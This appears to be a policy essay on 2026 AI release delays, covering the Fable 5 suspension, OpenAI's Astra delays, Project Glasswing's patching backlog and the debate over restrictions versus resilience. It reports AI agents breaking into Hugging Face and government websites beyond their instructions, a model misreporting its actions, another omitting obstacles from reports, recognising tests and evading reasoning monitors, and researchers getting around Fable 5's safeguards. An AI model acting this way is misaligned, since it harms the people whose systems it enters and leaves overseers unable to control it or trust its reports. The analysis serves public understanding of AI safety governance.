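Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a more advanced model for cybersecurity, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 12 June 2026, after learning of their report, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

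The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreign users from American ones in time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

Before the models returned, Anthropic improved its safety classifier, a separate program that checks users' requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic and government staff tested Fable 5 together. Anthropic also committed to working with the government on standards for assessing the security of future models, as the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, noted in a letter of 26 June. That day the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic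 began restoring access the next day.

The repair made Fable 5 less useful for some ordinary work. RANE (2026) reports that Anthropic expected some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8. A classifier cannot always distinguish a programmer who wants to fix a fault from one who wants to exploit it, so a stricter setting blocks more requests from both.

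The order restricted who could use the models. The repair was an improved classifier that restricted what any user could do with them, and Anthropic could have made it without taking the models offline, as companies routinely do when someone reports a weakness. The suspension's main benefit was therefore preventing misuse during those 18 days, and it may have sped up the repair. But it also took the models away from people who were using them to find and fix flaws in their own software.

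### OpenAI's delays in 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents running one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted, days before one of OpenAI's announcements, that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on.

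OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the results of the delay. More testing confirmed the critical rating. OpenAI isolated its training computers better, added monitoring that can stop a model in the middle of a task, and restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It also compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
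|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

In the first row, Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, though other safeguards might stop those requests. Neither row measures what the delay achieved, because both compare Astra with an older model, not with Astra as it was in early August. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the results, and some of these changed the earliest stages of training. Those changes must have come before the delay.

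On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had reached selected organisations on 3 September. OpenAI had called that version its most aligned model, meaning the one that best kept to what people wanted, especially the limits they set. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The week before it shelved the model, OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions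 and, among other things, entered government websites without permission.

A model that exceeds its task can do damage, and if it also misreports its actions, the damage is harder to find. The episode also shows that a repair to one model may not carry over to the next, so developers have to test again and often repeat the work. In this respect, alignment is more like maintaining a stockpile than fixing the Y2K bug.

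OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead of a corrected GPT-6.1. It published its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the report's main findings. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those in which it worked as an agent, which suggests that OpenAI had largely repaired the tendency to exceed assigned tasks. But GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so a problem similar to the second fault remained. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. It adjusted what the model refuses, but Mowshowitz says this only partly solved the problem.

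These findings compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than with the shelved model, so they do not show how much OpenAI repaired or how. Such repairs are also hard to verify, because GPT-6.2 gave more signs than GPT-6 of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Y2K tests did not have this problem, because a payroll program behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Mowshowitz argues that because models are learning to recognise tests, a score that stays level means developers are losing ground. A level score could also mean that the model has not changed, and the tests alone cannot distinguish the two.

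Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The company knew the most about the model but also had the most to lose from delay, because a rival was still releasing models and a stock market listing was ahead. The June order shows that a government can make such a decision, but also how blunt its action can be. The order came after release, relied on another company's discovery, and cut off far more people than it named.

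### Where the work went

These delays produced three kinds of results: knowledge about a model, safeguards on the model or the computers that run it, and protections in the outside world that still work if someone misuses the model or builds another like it.

| Delay | Knowledge | Safeguards | Outside protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, nine months | Credibility, propaganda and detection studies | None, the model was unchanged | Text samples and a detector |
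| GPT-4, seven months | Expert testing | Training to refuse harmful requests | None reported |
| gpt-oss, three weeks | Worst-case test of misuse | None reported | None reported |
| Fable 5, 18 days | Government testing | Stricter classifier | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, four weeks | Critical rating confirmed | Refusals, monitoring, limited access | Two software flaws reported |
| GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2, seven weeks | Two failed evaluations | Partial repair of behaviour | None reported |

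Astra discovered the two flaws in the last column during a test, and OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI also planned to widen defenders' access to Astra after the release, so the wider access would not help them during the delay.

Whether the nearly empty column matters depends on the danger. If the worry is that GPT-6.1 will exceed its instructions, repairing or shelving it is enough, and nobody outside OpenAI needs to do anything. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals, training that model to refuse them only postpones the danger until an open-weight model reaches the same level, which for hacking skills takes only months. A hospital that has done nothing in those months is then no safer than before.

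The companies had practical reasons to work mainly on their own models. Their staff could change a classifier or a training run in weeks and measure the result. Hospitals would have to install any protection themselves, which takes far longer than any of the 2026 delays in the table. In one delay that year, however, Anthropic restricted the release of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, so that selected organisations could use it to repair their software first.

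## A release delay used to repair the world's software: Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company said it would not release the model to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to repair their software before criminals had anything similar. The public got a version of the model nine weeks later, and the repairs continue. The project has found flaws much faster than people can fix them. Companies have repaired a good deal of their own code, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software have fallen further behind.

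### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its hacking ability came from its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch statement, reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also wrote exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take over a computer or steal from it.

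Anthropic said it had no safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Claude Mythos, and it expected other developers to build similar models soon. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access at launch, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. In June about 150 more organisations joined, many of them in power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

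### From a found flaw to an updated machine

Most of these flaws are mistakes in particular programs, so a patch can remove them, unlike the weaknesses in encryption that AI companies disclosed in December. But finding a mistake does not protect anyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, describes the work that has to follow in open-source code:

1. Someone reproduces the flaw to make sure it is real, and judges how serious it is.
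2. The finder checks that nobody has already fixed it and sends the maintainers a detailed report.
3. The maintainers write a patch, test it and publish it. This takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.
4. Everyone who runs the software installs the new version.

By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to install the patch. A published patch also helps attackers, who can study what it changes. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. An unpatched machine can therefore be in more danger after the patch comes out than before.

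The model made flaws much easier to find but did much less to speed up the later steps. Anthropic wrote in May that progress in software security had once depended on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depended on how quickly they could verify, report and patch them.

### The count at each stage

Anthropic publishes its open-source results on a dashboard, which gives totals for each stage, and in a ledger, which lists individual flaws. Some flaws appear in the ledger only as a coded fingerprint until it is safe to publish the details.

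| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Candidates checked by people | 1,752 (serious only) | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (serious only) | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

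The May totals for reports and patches come from Coopersmith's post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The August figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Most of the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

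In May the model rated 6,202 of its candidate flaws as serious (high or critical severity). Outside security firms had checked most of the 1,752 in the table. They confirmed 91% of these as real but only 62% as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

### Why maintainers fell behind

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing the fixes, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

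By November, lack of time no longer explained much of the gap between flaws reported and flaws patched. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, they would have fixed only 39% of them.

The dashboard totals also give a rough measure of repair capacity. In the 23 weeks between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23:

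*Weekly growth in backlog = flaws reported − flaws patched = 149 − 23 = 126*

The number of reported flaws without a recorded patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers recorded about 24 patches a week before late August and 21 a week afterward, so the extra reports did not produce faster repairs. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog. The actual time is probably shorter, because Anthropic misses some patches and some reports will prove to be duplicates or harmless bugs.

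Maintainers were also receiving reports from other people who used AI. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said security reports had doubled in a year, and the Atlantic Council says open-source maintainers are being pushed to the limit of their capacity.

Anthropic also ran short of people. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, published in October 2026, reports that Anthropic's staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The company launched a free scanner that sends reports to projects before anyone has checked them. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Maintainers get warnings sooner this way, but they have to sort real flaws from false alarms themselves.

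At curl, that sorting took a lot of work for little benefit. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the first 34, he found that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to judge the other nine. People and AI tools had already searched curl's code many times, so other projects may get more from the scanner.

Project Glasswing launched with $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations. Credits cover the use of a model to find flaws and suggest patches, but not a volunteer's time to decide whether a patch is safe. A person still needs to review AI-written patches because they can introduce new flaws, as tests by two security companies have shown. SecurityWeek reports that in August Anthropic added a $35 million fund, also in credits, for organisations that help maintainers.

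Maintainers may soon have less time to fix serious flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give them 30 days to work on a serious flaw before its details become public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is twice the average time for a serious patch, but the average excludes flaws that haven't been fixed.

### Companies repairing their own code

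The figures look far better where one organisation owns the code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in a single release while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla could find a flaw, write the patch and send it to users without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, although an "issue" may be much less serious than a flaw an attacker could use.

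*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives Anthropic's largest figure, 129,000 verified flaws that partners found between April and July. Another 5,500 came from open-source scanning. Anthropic based the partners' total on a survey of only some of them and expected the project's true impact to be at least five times higher. About a quarter of these flaws had so far been rated serious. The total is not comparable with Mozilla's 271 because it counts verified flaws, many of which may still be unpatched.

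Even the partners' repairs do not show how many machines became safer. A bank can patch its own servers, but a company that sells network equipment has to wait for thousands of customers to install its update. None of the published totals include installations. The year 2000 repairs and the new encryption methods also ran into trouble at the installation stage.

Companies that own their code don't always repair it quickly either. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that uses a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the software's makers had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of the others were still unfixed.

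### The critics

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic kept most details secret because publishing them before users had installed patches would put those users at risk. That is a good reason to hide unpatched flaws, but not to withhold the number of flaws each partner has fixed.

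Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the ledger more closely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". Between VulnCheck's September and November counts, the number of findings rose by almost 12,000, but the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

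The comparison is too harsh. The 37,966 are candidates, and nobody had checked five-sixths of them. It is fairer to start with the flaws reported to maintainers, who had fixed 4% of them according to the ledger or 12% according to the dashboard. The ledger also seems to miss many fixes. Garrity himself has found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, more than twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

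But the mismatch between the ledger and the dashboard is a problem for Anthropic too. The usual wait of about 45 days before publishing details could explain why recent patches are missing from the ledger, but not why the ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed in November, when the dashboard had already counted 421 patches in late August. Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's criticism.

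VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings people reviewed were real, because the ledger lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. The claim and the ledger can be consistent, because Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if it duplicates an earlier report or maintainers choose not to fix it. The rate therefore measures how often the model is right about a flaw, and is a poor guide to how many new flaws worth fixing it has reported.

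Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may have reason to play down flaws in their own software, but the outside firms had also lowered many of Claude's ratings in May. An overloaded volunteer who works through reports in Claude's order of severity will spend time on minor flaws before getting to dangerous ones.

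Anthropic and VulnCheck both gain from the accounts they give. Anthropic sells the models that find flaws, and it benefits when customers and investors believe those models are uniquely powerful. It filed for a stock market listing about a week before it released Fable 5, and was valued at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November. VulnCheck sells data that companies use to decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if people believe that most of the flaws AI finds do not matter. VulnCheck's figures come largely from Anthropic's published records, which anyone can check, but outsiders cannot check the partners' figure of 129,000.

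### How much time defenders had

The delay ended for the public on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the improved version that Anthropic gave to its existing partners, but with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of product management for research said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw both models for almost three weeks.

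Anthropic therefore ended the delay when it judged its safeguards ready, and the state of the world's software had little influence on the timing. Most of the serious flaws it had reported in open-source code were still unpatched. If Fable 5's safeguards work, those flaws will become much more dangerous only when attackers can get a similar model without safeguards, most likely an open-weight one.

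Britain's AISI calls the interval before that happens "preparation time". It estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, which would put the arrival of an open-weight model like Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that this lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

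Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures that jump by combining about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the trend, they would take about seven months longer than that to match Mythos Preview.

| Basis for the estimate | When comparable models become widely available |
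|---|---|
| AISI's lag, counted from April 2026 | August–November 2026 |
| The same lag plus Epoch AI's seven-month jump | March–June 2027 |
| Anthropic's forecast of 6–12 months, made in June 2026 | December 2026–June 2027 |

Anthropic's forecast covers models from many other companies, both closed and open-weight, that might lack safeguards. The middle row assumes open-weight models keep improving at a steady rate, but their lag was already shrinking, so they may catch up sooner.

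An assessment in July gives a more direct measurement. The Chinese company Moonshot AI was then about to release the weights of its model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, and with the most capable American models. One test asked each model to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The other was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

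| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploit writing | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws exploited fully, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, especially at turning a flaw into full control of a program, but it got much further into the network than a model released only a month earlier. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so one success in ten shows that the model can threaten small, poorly protected networks more than it can threaten large companies. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

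By the end of July, anyone could download a model with part of the ability that Anthropic had withheld in April. That model still could not write complete exploits for well-protected software, the skill in which Mythos Preview had made its largest advance.

### Attacks so far

By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a publishing system, and the other in Rejetto, a file-sharing program. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated. A successful programme would also produce a low number, because attackers have less use for a flaw that has a patch. The better test will be whether attackers exploit the thousands of flaws that maintainers know about but have not fixed.

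More general figures are mixed. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were published in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The number flagged for urgent repair, because attackers were using them or were likely to, did not grow much. But attackers were getting faster. For the published flaws they exploited, the median wait before an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. That was before Kimi K3, so open-weight models of its level cannot be the cause.

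Attackers have also tried to use Anthropic's models directly. A summary on Anthropic's *Security* page says the company disrupted several such operations in the eight months before September. In November attackers hit several American agencies, including the Air Force, according to a CBS News report quoted in Slashdot's *More Cyberattacks. But Will They Force Us To Better Secure Our Systems?* (2026). Such attacks are weak evidence about Glasswing unless investigators find out how the attackers got in, since a stolen password can work as well as a flaw found by AI.

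Hurried repairs can also do harm. Within six days that month, Microsoft's office software failed for nearly 24 hours, American aviation authorities stopped all flights for more than four hours, and customers of two large banks lost access to their money. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, relays an anonymously sourced report that bank executives and the National Security Agency blamed the failures on attempts to fix weaknesses that AI models had found. The official explanations only partly fit this account. Microsoft blamed a faulty July update, but the aviation authorities' problem arose while a contractor was replacing copper wiring.

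### What would have happened without the delay

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it for nine weeks before Fable 5's safeguards were ready. Maintainers patched few open-source flaws in those weeks. Judging by the rate recorded over the summer, they had fixed about 160 by 9 June, out of thousands that the model had probably found. Mozilla alone had fixed more than that. The partners probably fixed many more, since one of them, Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs by late May, but there is no published total of their repairs.

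Some of those repairs would have happened without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but part of that rise may reflect higher spending on the search. Older models could already find many flaws. In three weeks, companies using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic's ledger also lists 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before it reported them. However, Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests that the new model found flaws its predecessor had missed, unless Mozilla also searched much harder.

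Giving partners early access and keeping the model from the public were separate decisions. Anthropic could have released the model in April and still paid for the partners' scans. The partners would have found the same flaws, but attackers could have been looking for them too. The scanning programme therefore gets credit for finding the flaws, and the delay only for the repairs that partners completed before attackers could catch up. Repairs made since June count as a gain only if they are in place before attackers get a comparable model without safeguards.

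The delay probably did more to hold back attackers than to speed up repairs. Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in writing exploits, which criminals need for every attack but maintainers can often fix flaws without. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month and was somewhat weaker at writing exploits. Its release did not lead to a wave of disastrous attacks, so an open release of Mythos Preview might not have either. But Epoch AI expects that if Mythos-level skills were widely available, people would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks, and open-source maintainers have not started patching faster.

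## What AI restrictions would need for the delay to be used

Volunteers and large companies had the same months to repair their software after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and the companies repaired far more. Contrasts like this are the best evidence of what makes people use extra time, because both groups face the same danger at the same time. The table scores every case against the seven conditions suggested earlier and splits a case in two where it contains such a contrast. A dash means a condition hardly applies.

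| Case | Fixed date | Test of completion | Owner with money | Repair capacity | Substitutes | Upkeep | Opponent | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000, before 1996 | Yes | Yes | No | Idle | Yes | – | None | Poor |
| Year 2000, from 1997 | Yes | Yes, checked by outsiders | Yes | Enough | Yes | – | None | Good |
| Ozone, 1974–1985 | No | Few limits to check | In a few countries | Enough | For spray cans | None | None | Stalled |
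| Ozone, from 1987 | Set by treaty | Tonnes reported | Yes | Enough | Came with the rules | Reviews and a fund | A few cheats | Good |
| Encryption, large platforms | Own targets | Yes | Yes | High | Almost free | Automatic | Spies | Good for key exchange |
| Encryption, other owners | Distant | Yes | Often not | Low | Need upgrades | Weak | Spies | Poor |
| Pandemics, US and Britain | No | Exercises | Often not | Shrinking | – | Lapsed | None | Poor |
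| Pandemics, Taiwan and South Korea | No | Drills and checks | Yes | Enough in 2020 | – | Mostly in law | None | Good in 2020 |
| After Munich, British air defence | No | Partly | Yes | Growing | – | Yes | Germany | Some gain |
| After Munich, British army | No | Partly | Late | Low | – | Late | Germany | Net loss |
| AI companies' own models | No | Unreliable | Yes | Enough | – | Repeated for each model | Rival developers | Good for the model only |
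| Glasswing, companies' code | No | Yes | Yes | High | – | Yes | Attackers | Fairly good |
| Glasswing, volunteers' code | No | Yes | Owner without money | Low | – | Weak | Attackers | Poor |

### Which conditions hold up

The explanation that best fits these contrasts is whether someone with money was responsible for the work. In each pair, the side that did better had someone who could carry the work from the decision to the installed repair. US agencies sped up their year 2000 repairs only after officials took charge and graded them, although the deadline had never moved. Taiwan's law named the authority responsible for drills and stockpiles, while Britain's list of actions from Exercise Alice named nobody. Cloudflare could change its customers' encryption without waiting for them to act.

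Repair capacity matters too, but it is hard to separate from ownership because Mozilla and Cloudflare control their software and also have paid engineers. The volunteers help to separate the two. They control their code, but that was not enough because they lack the hours to repair it.

Tests of whether work was finished helped mainly when someone other than the people doing the work ran them, as with the Medicare systems that officials had wrongly reported as ready. Testing is harder for AI companies because their models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

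A fixed deadline helps less than the year 2000 story suggests, and it seems to help people finish preparing more than it helps them start. Programmers knew that date for decades and did little. Earlier national targets for encryption made little difference, and Taiwan prepared for an epidemic without knowing when it would come.

Affordable substitutes result partly from good policy. Chemical companies knew of promising substitutes for CFCs before 1985, but they built factories only when they expected limits on CFCs. One good comparison supports the case for upkeep. Taiwan and Canada both suffered SARS in 2003, but only Taiwan kept its masks usable. However, Taiwan also had a lasting fear of outbreaks in China, which could explain both the law and the upkeep.

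Having an opponent affects what preparation achieves more than how much preparation is done. In the year after Munich, Britain's air defences improved against Germany, but its position on land got worse. This is the only case here in which an opponent clearly gained more than the defender, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

Seven cases are too few to rank seven conditions. If the conditions had no predictive value and each matched a case's outcome only by coin toss, any single condition would match at least six of the seven outcomes about 6% of the time, but at least one of the seven conditions would do so about 36% of the time. The cases are also famous mainly for how they ended, and anyone who scores them knows the ending, which makes it easy to find a responsible owner behind each success. A fairer test would start from an old list of warnings, such as a decade of audit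 reports, and score the conditions before looking up what happened. Until someone does that, ownership and repair capacity are the conditions most likely to matter, and the rest are reasonable guesses.

### What the AI camps disagree about

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want lasting restrictions because they think defenders will lose some contests no matter how much time they get. A pathogen multiplies while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Operators of power and water systems often cannot patch a machine because it must run continuously or its maker has gone out of business, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Nobody can recall published model weights, so they want states to agree not to release any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They expect every barrier to be imperfect, so they rely on several at once. In their view, similar controls have helped keep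 nuclear, chemical and biological catastrophes rare.

Toner thinks the comparison with uranium fails because the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI skill keeps falling. If the uranium needed for a bomb had shrunk similarly, inspectors would eventually have had to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of it. Limits on chips can slow the few developers who train the largest models, but they cannot stop someone from running an older model on a gaming computer. She would therefore delay wide release a little and work hard on defences in the meantime. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation really want something similar, a delay of a year or two.

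Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months in hacking, which supports Toner on this point. Her plan could still fail, as she admits. Several dangers might arrive within a few years, or a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could end the protection restrictions give, and that the damage would be greater if society had prepared nothing else. They cite software security, where free tools have for years found flaws faster than any person could. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and nobody had to restrict the tools. They concede that the early internet first went through a bad period in which 15-year-olds could bring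 down major websites.

The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor propose requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local owners to act. They say that the US government is bad at this, and that restrictions tempt officials because the president can impose them alone. The history of pandemic budgets supports their view of the government, but it also makes their remedy look less likely to happen. They accept that government tests before a model's release could give defenders time, so in practice they are closer to Toner than their criticism of nonproliferation suggests.

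Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives governments a more selfish reason to invest in resilience. If AI accidents become common, a country that limits the damage keeps more of the gains from AI each year and could overtake a rival that developed the technology first. Spending on resilience would then bring benefits in ordinary years, which pandemic stockpiles rarely do.

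AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes a different part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, their view that AI spreads slowly through important work. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals, and argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their argument about slow adoption concerns jobs, and that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

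That answer is correct, but it is bad news for defenders. A criminal can switch to a better model in an afternoon, while a hospital needs a budget, a contractor and a time when it can turn its systems off. Doctors' use of chatbots does not show that the hospital can move any faster.

The AI Futures Project warns against putting off preparation because a danger is uncertain. In early March 2020, some people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to plan for because it depended on unproven assumptions. The group accepts that distant risks are harder to prevent, but argues that uncertainty does not justify acting as if there were no risk. This advice is soundest for defences that take a long time to build, which would come too late if people started only once they were sure of the danger.

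None of this protects anyone from AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The AI Futures Project argues that defenders have no protection if their AI and the attackers' AI are both unreliable in this way, and Toner excludes this danger from her plan. A delay could help against it only if developers used the time to understand and repair the models themselves.

### Whether a delay takes the pressure off

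In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions draw attention away from defences nearer to where an attack would land. People who feel safe may work more slowly. If work goes at a steady pace, a delay leaves them better protected only when:

*Pace with the delay ÷ pace without it > months available without the delay ÷ months available with it*

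If a restriction extends the time to prepare from six months to eighteen, it still helps when preparation slows to half its previous pace, because the break-even point is one third. If it extends the time from six months to nine, preparation must stay above two thirds of its previous pace. Short delays are therefore the easiest to waste, and AI restrictions are most likely to produce short delays.

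In some of the cases, people put off preparing when they had more time. Chamberlain refused to speed up rearmament after Munich, and people in Taiwan were slow to seek COVID-19 vaccines while the virus was almost absent. Limits on CFCs instead prompted action, because they applied to the companies that had to develop substitutes. A restriction on AI models applies to AI developers, so it would put no pressure on hospitals, water companies and DNA suppliers unless the same law also required them to act.

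### Tying the delay to work

The simplest way to link a restriction to defensive work is through money. A legislature could fund the work in the same law, and for several years longer than the restriction lasts, so that agencies could hire permanent staff. The money should go to whatever is scarcest, which for open-source software is maintainers' time rather than more use of a model that finds flaws.

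The law could also assign responsibility for each task. NSCEB's *strengthening gene synthesis security desired outcomes and capabilities*, a proposal from a commission that advises the US Congress on biotechnology, recommends that Congress put one body in charge of securing the production of synthetic genes. That body would set a basic level of security, run exercises to find its limits, improve the rules and report regularly to the responsible congressional committees.

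Those reports should count protection that works where people need it, such as updated machines or suppliers that pass a surprise test. Many of the failed preparations would have looked successful if judged by the number of plans written and goods ordered. Someone outside the agency should check a sample of the reported results.

Early access, as in Project Glasswing, lets defenders start work before the danger spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing extended to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, and they want rewards for experts who find flaws outside the technology industry. Most of these places would also need someone to install the fixes.

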